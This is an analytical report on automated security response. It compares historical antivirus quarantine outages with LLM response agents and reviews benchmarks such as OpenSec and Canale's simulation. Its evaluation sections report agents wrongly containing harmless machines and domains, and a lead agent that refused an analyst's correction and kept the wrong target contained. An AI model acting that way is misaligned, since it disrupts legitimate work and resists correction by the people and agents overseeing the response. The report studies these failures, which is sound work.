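# Lessons from automated-defense outages for language-model response agents

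## From fixed response rules to agents that choose the response

In computer security, automated response means letting software act against a suspected attack without waiting for a person. The software might remove a file, cut a computer off from the network or lock an account. Antivirus programs have done this for decades, mostly without anyone noticing. Occasionally, though, the software causes an outage by mistakenly disabling a harmless system file or a working server, sometimes on thousands of machines at once.

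By 2026 large security vendors were connecting language models to the same controls. A *response action* is any change to a system meant to stop a suspected attack. A *response agent* is a language model that investigates security alerts and can take response actions through software tools. Older products follow a rule written in advance, whereas a response agent examines the evidence and chooses the action itself. How far the lessons of the old outages apply to the new agents depends on this difference, which is easiest to see by following one alert.

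### One login, from log entry to locked account

Suppose someone logs in to a finance employee's account at 3:10 on a Sunday morning, from a country where the company has no office. The company's identity service, which checks passwords and grants access, records the account, the time, the network address and that the login succeeded. This record means very little on its own, because people travel and some of them work on Sundays.

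Detection software reads these logs continuously. In this case, it finds that the same address tried one common password on four hundred accounts in the previous hour and got into only the finance account. The software raises an alert for what security staff call a password spray. This example is ordinary, since Microsoft lists both password sprays and the account takeovers that follow them among the alerts its triage agent can handle.

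The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Microsoft's guide for such teams lists the incident queue first among the daily tasks. An incident is a group of alerts that seem to belong to the same attack. An analyst opens this one and checks whether the employee is abroad, whether anyone has set up a new inbox rule that hides replies about invoices (a common preparation for payment fraud), and whether the employee's laptop has done anything odd. To check the laptop, the analyst uses endpoint protection, software on each laptop and server (the "endpoints") that records which programs start there and can stop them. The analyst then decides whether the incident is a real attack or a false alarm and, if it is real, moves to containment.

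Containment means cutting the suspected account, machine or file off from everything else, mostly through four actions. Quarantining a file moves or removes it so that nothing can run it. Isolating a host (any computer on the network) blocks nearly all its traffic, usually leaving one channel open so that staff can still examine it. Disabling an account stops its owner from logging in. Blocking an address makes firewalls or endpoints refuse its traffic. Products offer milder and harsher versions of each. Microsoft's Defender security suite can disable a user, which suspends the account itself, or "contain" one, which, according to Microsoft, leaves the account active in the identity service so that only the protected machines refuse it. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* also describes restricting which applications may run. AI systems can now be targets too. *Microsoft unveils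 tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports on features that can block a customer's own agent from making changes or shut it down.

All of these responses stop legitimate work as effectively as they stop an attacker. If the detection software misread the log and the login came from the employee in a hotel room, the company has disabled the account of the person who runs payroll, an error called *wrongful containment*.

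### Rules, detectors and agents

The oldest way to choose a response is a fixed rule, such as a detection signature (if a file matches this pattern, quarantine it) or a written playbook (if a password spray succeeds, disable the account and open a ticket). The same condition always produces the same action, and anybody can read and test the rule beforehand. But the rule covers only what its author thought of. The password-spray playbook will disable the account that runs the payment system just as it would an intern's, unless somebody wrote an exception. In an article on automatic device isolation, Microsoft fairly criticizes static playbooks for reacting to single alerts and needing constant manual tuning, though it was promoting an alternative.

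That alternative is *automatic attack disruption*, a feature of Defender that replaces the single condition with a statistical judgment. Defender merges signals from endpoints, identities, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them without human intervention. The judgment comes from several kinds of models, including, according to Microsoft, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Using a language model doesn't by itself make a product a response agent. In attack disruption, the models trigger actions that Microsoft's engineers built in, such as isolating a device, disabling a user or containing an address.

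Because the feature acts without waiting for approval, Microsoft has added several safeguards. New detectors first run in audit mode, where they record what they would have done but change nothing, and Microsoft then releases them gradually. Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against it because exempt machines are less protected. Staff can reverse every action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that they can click on the contained device or user in the incident view and release it. Isolation also expires after a set time. Reversal and expiry limit how long a wrongly isolated machine stays offline, but they can't recover the time already lost.

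Microsoft also keeps containment detectors at a confidence level of 99% or higher, which means that at least 99 of every 100 detections are correct. This figure measures precision, not how many attacks the detectors miss. Microsoft calculates it from its own production data, using both expert review and further machine-learning output to sort detections into true and false, so it isn't an independent measurement. Across a very large number of customers, one wrong action in a hundred still locks out many people.

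A response agent chooses its steps as it works instead of following a sequence written in advance. Its operator gives a language model a description of the job, the alert, and a list of tools, each with a short description, for tasks such as searching the login records, fetching a laptop's process history, or isolating a device. The model writes a request to use one tool. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model produces a verdict and a response. For the Sunday login, an agent might search the records, find the spray, look for new inbox rules, and discover one that forwards mail to a second employee's account. It might then find that this account also had an odd login, and only then propose disabling both accounts.

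Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, date the change to the years after 2020, when retrieval and tool use turned static models into systems that act over many steps. Earlier agents relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition. The survey also warns that a small compromise early in a long chain of steps can grow until the whole run fails. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* adds that agents are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

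The practical difference for someone approving such a system is how much they can check beforehand. They can read a playbook and list everything it will do. With attack disruption, they can list the actions, but perhaps not every circumstance that will trigger them. With a response agent, the only complete list they can make is of its tools and permissions, which may be long.

### What Microsoft had deployed by late 2026

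The largest current example is Microsoft's Project Perception. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* introduced it in July 2026 as a system of cooperating agents in three teams: red agents look for ways an attacker could get in, blue agents investigate, and green agents fix and harden. A preview began on August 3, and in November Microsoft (2026) renamed the product Microsoft Perception and announced its general availability. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists four blue agents and a Recon Agent, but no green agent, as generally available, with integrations and vulnerability shielding still in preview.

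Two of the agents are directly relevant to containment. The Triage Agent reads incoming alerts and reaches a verdict on each. Microsoft says it can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but this figure doesn't measure how often its verdicts are right. The Attack Investigation Agent takes the confirmed threats, searches across endpoints, identities, email and cloud resources, builds a timeline and recommends a response. Customers can set triggers so that both agents start before an analyst opens the alert.

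Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026) lists familiar response actions among the recommendations: locking down compromised accounts, isolating devices, removing unauthorized access and blocking known indicators (addresses or files that staff already associate with an attack). Decisions about how to respond, however, "stay with the team." In the July demonstrations that Forrester described, green agents went as far as writing a fix for a vulnerable web application and opening a pull request, which a developer can accept or refuse. Blue agents also write new detections, which gives them some indirect influence on containment wherever a customer has tied detections to playbooks.

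Microsoft's agents also have tools for acting directly, which the company calls "actuators." Its current product page gives containing a threat as an example of their use. On that page, Microsoft promises approval before "critical" actions, while on the earlier preview page, *Project Perception*, it promised human sign-off on every "high-impact" action. Neither page lists which actions count. Daws (2026) reported in *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents* that high-impact actions still required approval at the November launch. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) summarizes the documented workflow, in which a reviewer can read the agent's reasoning, approve or reject the action, suggest another one or stop the session. But the customer helps decide when this review happens. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project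 Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) pointed out that each organization would have to decide which actions need approval and how narrow an agent's permissions should be.

Microsoft's attack disruption can take only a small set of actions but takes them without asking, whereas Perception's investigation agent has a much wider scope but hands its conclusion to a person. Microsoft plans to bring the two closer together. Montenegro (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* that Microsoft held autonomous remediation back from the preview and planned to introduce reversible actions, such as isolating a machine, later in 2026, while keeping riskier ones, such as patching a host, under human approval. Outside security, the combination already exists. Microsoft documents an agent for running cloud applications that asks before restarting a service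 when in review mode, and restarts it and reports afterwards when in autonomous mode. Customers can choose the mode separately for each trigger.

Other vendors are moving the same way. Montenegro names Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne as shipping some form of agentic security, and notes that Google's CodeMender, which rewrites vulnerable code, also gives the finished patch to a developer before anyone deploys it. In AiSOC, a small open-source project, response plans are dry runs until a person approves them or software promotes them to real actions. Each type of action has its own confidence threshold, and the documentation gives the examples of 0.90 for blocking an address and 0.60 for closing an alert. Not every defender would want the lower threshold for closing alerts, since an alert closed by mistake may be an attack that nobody looks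 at again.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Having a person approve every response could reduce wrongful containment, but an attack can spread during the wait. Microsoft compares two campaigns that used similar methods to phish for account access. The earlier one, about a year before, took roughly fourteen days. The recent one took 85 minutes and went from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If that growth was steadily exponential (an assumption, since Microsoft gives only the endpoints), the number of targets doubled about every ten minutes and would have grown seven- or eightfold during a half-hour wait for approval. These are people targeted, not accounts lost, and Microsoft chose the comparison to open a product announcement. Still, if a SOC has nobody on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, even a much slower campaign would spread before anyone could approve a response.

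Agents that investigate attacks shorten part of the delay. Microsoft reports that in one test at the technology firm Insight Enterprises, the Attack Investigation Agent reached the same conclusions as the security team and saved about 30 minutes of a 90-minute job. The investigation still takes about an hour, most of the length of the 85-minute campaign, before anyone decides how to respond.

Attack disruption removes the wait for a person, and Microsoft gives a timed example from QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detection engines fired at 09:23:20. Defender selected isolation at 09:25:02, started the isolation playbook fourteen seconds later and had the machine off the network at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alert. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let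 the attacker steal credentials and gain a lasting foothold. That is plausible, though a single case can't show what would have happened otherwise. The 128 seconds also leave out the time before the alert. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have already had anything from about a minute to most of an hour.

A little arithmetic shows when acting at once makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the extra damage if containment waits for a person, and *C* the cost of containing something harmless. Suppose, generously, that the person would always get the answer right, only later. Then immediate containment has the lower expected cost whenever

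*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At 99% precision, this condition holds until the harm from a wrongful containment (*C*) reaches 99 times the harm from the delay (*L*). It will nearly always hold for one office laptop isolated for a limited time, which is consistent with Microsoft supporting automatic isolation only on workstations. It may well fail for a server that a hospital needs to admit patients. At 60% precision, it fails if *C* is more than one and a half times *L*.

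Refusing ever to act automatically therefore also does harm, and for low-impact, reversible actions on single machines it probably does more harm than the occasional mistake. However, the inequality treats each mistake as a separate event that does a known amount of harm. A faulty rule that reaches every machine running the same software repeats one mistake many thousands of times, so *C* is no longer just the harm from disrupting one laptop.

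## How automated quarantine caused outages

Antivirus vendors send out new detection rules most days, and the software on customers' machines applies them without human approval. Between 2010 and 2026, five *false positives*, or matches with harmless files, caused outages that differed greatly in how much broke and how long repairs took. How badly the rule misjudged the file explains little of that difference.

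### McAfee, 2010: the file that ran the network

On April 21, 2010, McAfee released update 5958 to its virus definitions, the rules its software uses to detect malware. A company statement printed by Krebs on Security (2010) gives the release time as 6 a.m. Pacific. Prince (2010) reported in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that McAfee had meant the update to catch malware that attacks essential Windows programs and hides in memory. On Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the update caused McAfee's software to misidentify svchost.exe, a genuine part of Windows, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a.

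Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services, including networking. Malware often poses as one of these services, so a rule for catching it will probably have to refer to svchost.exe, as BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains. McAfee's rule caught svchost.exe itself instead of a malicious service. After the software quarantined the file, computers shut down, crashed to a blue screen or kept running without a network connection, according to an alert Newton (2010) published for Microsoft, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Others restarted repeatedly.

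Many companies used ePolicy Orchestrator, McAfee's tool for updating all their machines from one place. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, wrote that the tool appeared to have spread the bad update faster. Administrators couldn't use it to undo the damage because the affected machines had dropped off the network. McAfee removed the update from its download servers for corporate customers within five hours, but it had already copied the file to other servers. Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, reported from a McAfee engineer's briefing that the company had no quick way to withdraw those copies.

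McAfee estimated that the error hit less than half of 1% of its enterprise accounts, but a single account can be a very large company. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* relays a report that one multinational had 50,000 PCs restarting endlessly. A third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms, and state police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. According to McAfee, companies were unaffected if they had left an optional scan of running processes off, which was the default.

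To repair a machine, a technician started it in Safe Mode (a minimal version of Windows), copied in a small file that suppressed the faulty rule, and put svchost.exe back. One of Bruneau's readers found a script that copied in the file at every startup, but it worked only on machines that still had svchost.exe in place. McAfee published its own repair tool on the Friday, two days after the bad update, and told customers to carry it to each machine on portable media, but BetaNews pointed out that USB drives also depended on svchost.exe. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* confirms that McAfee's own list of symptoms included the loss of USB.

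The update had passed McAfee's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* quotes the company's explanation that it had recently changed its test environment. Jason reports from the briefing that an engineer had altered the environment to match a government defense customer's and that nobody had restored the standard one, so the tests missed the fault on Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

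### Sophos, 2012: an update that disabled updaters

On September 19, 2012, Sophos released a rule that one of its analysts had coded incorrectly. According to the company's advisory, reproduced in AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012), the rule matched "many binaries that have updating functionality." It therefore flagged software updaters, including Sophos's own. Sophos soon issued a fix, but many machines had already quarantined the component they needed to install it, as The Register reported in *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012).

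The bad update arrived almost everywhere at once. Berkeley Lab, in California, timed it at 1:20 p.m. local time. A reader of The Register had about 100 PCs start sending alerts at about 9:20 p.m., which is the same moment if the reader was in Britain. *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), a repost of the updated advisory, times the fix at 21:32 UTC, 72 minutes after Berkeley Lab's time. AusCERT's earlier copy gives 18:48 UTC, which would put the fix before the fault. *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012) reports the fix reaching customers at 21:39, which also fits the later time.

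What happened to a flagged file depended on a setting that each customer controlled. By default, Sophos denied access to the file but left it where it was. Customers could instead choose to have such files moved or deleted. The advisory accordingly gave different repairs:

- With "deny access," administrators had to get the corrected rule onto the machine, if necessary by telling Sophos to stop scanning its own folders for a while.
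- With "move," they also had to copy the files back to their original locations by hand.
- With "delete," they had to reinstall Sophos, and any other software that had lost files.

Two sites running Sophos offer about the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these outages, because the same rule hit both at the same hour and only the configured action differed. A reader of Liston's report, who worked at a medical facility, had set Sophos to move or delete suspect files. It deleted the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other products from hundreds of PCs, along with a component of the electronic health records program, which then crashed whenever anyone tried to open it. The reader described this as a threat to patient safety. An administrator called Christian, who had kept the default action, gave a calmer account in Ben_1234's forum thread, *Is anyone actually enabling Automatic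 Cleanup in their policies?* Christian came in to hundreds of alerts, found the advisory, set the exclusions and watched most of the machines recover. Those that didn't recover included some, three or four servers among them, where local administrators had rushed to deal with the supposed attack by deleting the reported files themselves.

Even with the default, some people had to repair machines by hand. Another of The Register's readers explained that Sophos's central console could send out a new policy but couldn't remove items from quarantine, so somebody still had to visit every affected machine. Some of the damage was hard to see. In an alert reposted in the forum thread *Sophos False Positives 9/19/2012* (2012), Sophos warned that other programs might appear to work but no longer update, and so would miss future security fixes. Eight weeks after the error, Ryerson University's *Update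 to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) still included instructions to help staff and students recognize a computer on which Sophos had never recovered.

Sophos had a 12-step test procedure that should have caught the bad rule. According to the company's post-incident report, quoted in iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*, reviewers missed the coding error, staff misread test results, and the test environments didn't match. The mismatch resembles McAfee's failure two years earlier.

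### Webroot, 2017: thirteen minutes

At 11:52 a.m. Mountain Time on April 24, 2017, a faulty rule at Webroot began classifying good applications as malware. Webroot (2017) said the error spread for 13 minutes. It first explained, in a *Critical Service Announcement* reposted on another forum, that it had wrongly marked as bad a folder that malware often targets. Such a rule would catch any program in the folder, which may be why some customers were affected much more than others. In Webroot's support thread *W32.Trojan.Gen. False Positive Fix* (2017), one administrator counted about nine affected systems out of more than 5,000. Another had about 435 quarantined programs to restore, and a manufacturer's entire engineering department couldn't work.

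Ars Technica's *AV provider Webroot melts down as update nukes hundreds of legit files* (2017) reports that Webroot's antivirus software quarantined several hundred files belonging to a test version of Windows at one company. It also quarantined hundreds of business applications, including some for tracking patients' appointments. Many of Webroot's customers were managed service providers, which look after the computers of many smaller businesses, so one provider could have thousands of sites to repair.

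Webroot corrected its verdicts centrally, but this didn't release the files its software had already quarantined. At first, its system for sending commands to customers' machines couldn't release them either. Releasing them manually meant logging in to the console and overriding the quarantine for each file. iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware* quotes a provider asking how to do this for over three thousand client sites. Even when the commands began to work, one forum user waited more than eight hours for the backlog to clear. In the same discussion, Webroot (2017) admitted that restoring everything from the cloud had "proven to be trickier than we anticipated."

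The error also made some of its damage harder to detect. One provider reported that Webroot had quarantined the probes it used to monitor customers' networks. The top level of its Webroot portal also failed to show some of the detections, so the provider learned of some damage only when customers phoned. Another risk came from uninstalling Webroot, which one provider did on every machine it managed. Webroot warned that this would make quarantined files unrecoverable. It released a repair tool for businesses on April 26, about two days after the error, which was roughly 200 times as long as the error had taken to do its damage. Two days after the release, Webroot still had about 80 support tickets open.

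### Microsoft Defender: lost shortcuts and restored certificates

Microsoft Defender made two mistakes of this kind. Microsoft corrected both rules quickly, but only one of the corrections also restored what Defender had removed.

The first involved an "attack surface reduction" rule, which blocks a kind of behavior common in attacks instead of looking for a particular malicious file. This rule was supposed to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. At 8:51 UTC on January 13, 2023, according to AppRiver's incident log (2023), Defender began misidentifying ordinary Windows shortcuts as violations of the rule and deleting them. A shortcut is the small file behind an icon in the Start menu or taskbar, and it tells Windows where to find a program. Most of the programs were still there, but people could no longer open them by clicking those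 icons. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* lists Chrome, Firefox, Slack and Adobe Acrobat among the many programs affected.

Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) explained that only customers who had set the rule to block suspicious behavior lost shortcuts. Administrators could stop the deletions by switching the rule to audit mode. Microsoft released a corrected update the next day, but it didn't restore the missing shortcuts. The company then published scripts to recreate them. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reported that some users had trouble with the scripts and wrote their own. A week after the error, the status in AppRiver's log was still "Restoring Service."

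The second mistake came with a signature update on April 30, 2026, which led Defender to identify certain DigiCert root certificates as a trojan and remove some of them. DigiCert issues digital certificates that let a computer check who runs a website or who published a program. Windows keeps a short list of *root certificates* that it uses to verify these certificates. If one is missing, Windows may stop trusting legitimate websites and programs that depend on it. Writing for DigiCert on May 4, Hanspal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that Microsoft had confirmed an error in its detection logic and released a new signature. DigiCert had misissued and revoked a few code-signing certificates that April, but Hanspal calls that a separate event.

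Customers only had to update Defender, which was supposed to restore the missing certificates automatically. Certificates were probably easier to restore than shortcuts because a root certificate is public and identical on every machine. Shortcuts depend on which programs somebody has installed and where, so a script has to work them out for each machine.

### CrowdStrike, 2024: an outage without a quarantine

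On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage without misidentifying any file as malware. Its Falcon software reads frequent content updates that describe suspicious behavior. One of these updates made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed.

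Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed on every restart, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in Safe Mode and delete one file, often after typing a long recovery key because the disk was encrypted. Technicians had made similar repairs for McAfee's customers fourteen years earlier.

More accurate detection would not have prevented this outage, because nothing in it depended on telling good files from bad ones. Millions of machines crashed, when it could have been a few hundred, because the update was released to all of them at once. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of simultaneous release, since the crash also cut machines off from the repair. But the fault crashed computers almost immediately, so a staged release, in which a small share of machines gets each update first, would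 very probably have exposed it.

Customers had used the same precaution against McAfee's errors. One of Bruneau's readers tried each update on a group of test machines before sending it to the rest and said the approach had served the company well. Jason listed delaying every update among the recommended defenses, but asked what would happen if everybody did it. Some machines have to take the update first, and those that wait lack protection against the newest malware. Staging also works only if the wait is longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. Even an hour between the first group and the second might have been enough with Webroot, but not for a Sophos customer whose only symptom was that Java had quietly stopped updating.

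### How a wrong verdict became an outage

In all five quarantine cases, the software reached a wrong verdict and automatically took a harmful action on many machines at nearly the same time. In most of them, the action also damaged the network connection, updater or stored copy that the repair needed. CrowdStrike's outage involved a crash instead of a wrong verdict and a quarantine.

These four factors multiply one another, so losing the route to recovery matters far more when the reach is large. Assuming a technician needs 15 minutes to repair one machine by hand, which is probably optimistic for a computer that keeps restarting, the multinational with 50,000 affected PCs would need 12,500 hours of work, or about six years of full-time work for one person. If the machines could still receive a correction over the network, repairing 50,000 would take little more staff time than repairing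 50.

To help identify the dominant factor in each outage, the table lists the single change that, in our judgment, would have removed most of the harm. The answer for Sophos depends on the customer.

| Outage | Dominant factor | The change that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Damaged route to recovery | Leaving the network working, so that the corrected update could reach the machines |
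| Sophos, 2012 (default setting) | Damaged route to recovery | Exempting Sophos's own updater from its rules |
| Sophos, 2012 ("move" or "delete") | Harmful action | Blocking files without moving or deleting them |
| Webroot, 2017 | Simultaneous reach | Trying the rule on a small group first |
| Defender shortcuts, 2023 | Harmful action | Keeping a copy of each deleted shortcut |
| Defender certificates, 2026 | Wrong verdict | A more accurate signature, since the repair was mostly automatic |
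| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Simultaneous reach | Releasing the update in stages |

The Webroot row is debatable, because the company's failure to release files centrally prolonged the outage by days. But the backlog of commands was partly a result of reach, since so many customers were trying to restore so many files at once. For McAfee, one could equally blame the choice to quarantine a file that Windows can't run properly without, but Christian points out in Ben_1234's thread that it hardly matters whether the software blocks, cleans or deletes a critical system file, because the machine will fail anyway. A milder action saved many Sophos customers but would probably not have saved McAfee's.

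The wrong verdict was the main factor only in the case of the DigiCert certificates. Accuracy still matters, since all five quarantine cases began with a bad match. But the McAfee and Sophos rules had both passed their vendors' tests, and no test procedure will catch every bad rule.

### Why fixed rules were easier to repair

Bad as these outages were, three properties of fixed rules made them easier to repair.

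Engineers could reproduce the faults because a fixed rule doesn't vary from one run to the next. By the afternoon of April 21, McAfee had identified the update, the file and the version of Windows involved. Anyone with all three, and with the optional scan switched on, could reproduce the failure and then check that the next update fixed it. Microsoft could likewise give customers the exact range of faulty Defender updates. Reproducing a fault still requires the right conditions, and McAfee and Sophos had both tested in environments that didn't match their customers'. A nondeterministic response agent may not repeat a fault even under identical conditions.

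The second is that everyone could list the possible actions in advance. A Sophos customer could look up one setting to learn whether the software had blocked, moved or deleted the flagged files, and therefore which repair to use. The Defender rule could either block or only record, so Microsoft could tell customers in a sentence who was at risk. Nobody could tell from the list which files a faulty rule would match, and the medical facility had no reason to expect Sophos to delete part of its health records program. But the list limited what the staff had to look for afterwards, whereas a response agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody has written down.

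Third, one corrected rule could stop the error everywhere. McAfee issued a new definitions file, Sophos a new rule, Webroot new verdicts, and Microsoft a new update in each of its two cases. None of them had to diagnose thousands of machines individually.

Reversing the damage centrally was harder, and it failed for different reasons. McAfee's correction couldn't reach machines that had lost their network connection. Sophos's correction could reach many machines, but it couldn't recreate the files that some of them had deleted, and Microsoft had the same problem with shortcuts. Webroot's files were still in quarantine, but the commands to release them came late or not at all. Some Webroot users also reported that machines they had repaired began quarantining the same applications again the next day. One said this happened under a different malware name and despite exclusions the user had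 added for those files. The certificates seem to be the only case where a central correction both stopped the error and undid nearly all of the damage.

After its own failure, Sophos planned to replace the "Delete" option with a quarantine from which customers could recover files, and to make its updating process more resilient, according to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors*. A recoverable quarantine would have spared the medical facility from replacing deleted files on hundreds of PCs. It would have helped McAfee's customers less, because many of them had svchost.exe in quarantine on computers that would not stay on long enough to restore it.

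## How often agents contain the wrong thing

The quarantine outages all began with a misjudged file, but a response agent can fail even after a correct diagnosis. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which one agent led a security team and another worked as its analyst. The lead contained a VPN gateway, a server through which staff connect from outside the office. The analyst found that the attack had run on a second gateway and that the contained one had only been renewing a certificate. It told the lead this and asked it to contain the right machine. The lead answered that it couldn't authorize a different target, and the wrong gateway remained in the final records.

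A test in which models only classify evidence would miss this failure, because the analyst had read the evidence correctly. Evaluators can catch it only by letting agents act and then checking what they did.

### OpenSec: the right target and others besides

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator built for this purpose. Each run, or episode, is a single incident. A language model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. Ordinary code fixes the order of these stages. The defending model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset users' accounts and submit a report. A program then scores the defending model by comparing the actions it carried out with a list of what the attacker used, so recommending a containment in the report earns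 nothing.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The share of episodes with at least one wrongful containment ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. When they acted, all four models identified the real threat, but they often contained harmless things too. By February 19, 2026, Barnes had added four more models, and *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) gives results for all eight. The table converts the percentages into counts out of 40 episodes. Its last column is explained below.

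| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Evidence-gated action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 26.7% |

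Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most restrained in large part because they often failed to act. In 15 of its 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 investigated and submitted a report without containing anything, and in all 15 the attacker got as far as sending data out. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it contained something harmless in 18 (72%). Kimi K2.5 did so in 18 of 21 (86%), a slightly worse rate than GPT-5.2's.

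The scoring limits the penalty for this kind of failure. A model earns one point for a right containment and loses half a point for a wrong one, while a missed one doesn't change the score. Barnes chose these values to expose models that contain too much. But *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, states that the penalty stops at one point for each type of action. After wrongly isolating two machines, a model can isolate the rest of the network without losing more points. Barnes acknowledges that the total score isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a model, and the counts of wrongful containments are more informative.

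The *evidence-gated action rate* is the share of a model's containment actions that came after it had fetched trusted evidence about the target. If a model isolates a machine without first searching for logs that mention it, the action fails this test even when the machine really was compromised. GPT-5.2 passed for only 37.5% of its actions. Barnes concludes that it often acts on habit, since it repeatedly isolated the machine the attacker was moving to and blocked harmless billing and HR domains. (Some human responders would defend isolating a machine in the attacker's path, so part of the count depends on the scoring program's strict definition.)

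Barnes proposes rewarding models for checking the evidence before they act. The table gives some reason to doubt that this would prevent wrongful containments, because the two models with the highest evidence-gated rates, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also had the most episodes with one. The evidence-gated rate measures whether a model looked at the evidence, but not whether the evidence supported the action.

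Barnes also uses "blast radius" in an unusual sense. The term normally means everything that a mistaken action, or a repeated mistake, can disrupt. In OpenSec's newer results, it means the ratio of wrong containment actions to right ones, which ranges from 0.21 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.79 for Opus 4.6 (about four wrong actions for every five right ones). This ratio counts isolating a laptop the same as isolating a payment server.

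These numbers are rough, because with 40 episodes a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 60%. The results also seem to depend heavily on the setup, since an earlier version of Barnes's paper, dated February 3, gave 72% for Sonnet 4.5 and 97% for GPT-5.2. Barnes noticed during development that models acted less when the evidence lacked realistic details about where it came from. According to the leaderboard, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without separate reasoning before they answered, which may have hurt their results. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, but they aren't necessarily more restrained. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly contained something in about twice as many episodes as Sonnet 4.5.

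A larger limitation is that every episode contains a real attack, including the episodes with wrongful containments, which Barnes's post says the models should have left alone. OpenSec therefore measures how much else an agent disrupts while it responds to an attack. It can't measure how often an agent would respond to a false alarm, and false alarms make up most of a real security team's queue.

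### Canale: faster containment of fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) did include false alarms. It simulates a company of 200 people, with systems modeled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Attacks happen among harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access to repair an outage. Detection software combines weak warning signs into alerts, and a language model labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review and gives a confidence level.

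Canale fed these verdicts into a simulation of three response policies. Under the first, a person reviews every alert after a delay that depends on working hours. Under the second, an automatic policy, a "malicious" verdict with at least 80% confidence isolates the suspect at once, a "benign" verdict closes the alert, and everything else goes to a person. The third is a stricter automatic policy that requires 95% confidence.

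When a person reviewed everything, the company contained 32 of 73 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. The automatic policy cut the median to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but contained only 17 attacks.

The automatic policy contained fewer attacks because the model closed many real ones as benign, and once it had closed every alert about an attack, nobody looked at that attack again. Detection software had found 39 of the 73 attacks before any model was involved. In Canale's triage tests, which used the same simulated days, language models closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of those 39. This loss roughly matches the gap of 15 between the two policies. The speed comparison is also less favorable to automation than it looks, because the 8.9-minute median covers only the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained, which may have been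 the more obvious ones.

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, and 2 of them hit harmless activity. Canale gives the example of an engineer isolated during an incident, which could easily prolong the incident. The stricter policy took 14 actions a day and made 1.3 mistakes. Since Canale scored a day and a half of activity, this probably means two mistakes instead of three, a difference too small to show that the stricter policy helped. Canale reports wrongful actions only for the automatic policies, so the comparison in effect assumes that human reviewers never contain the wrong thing.

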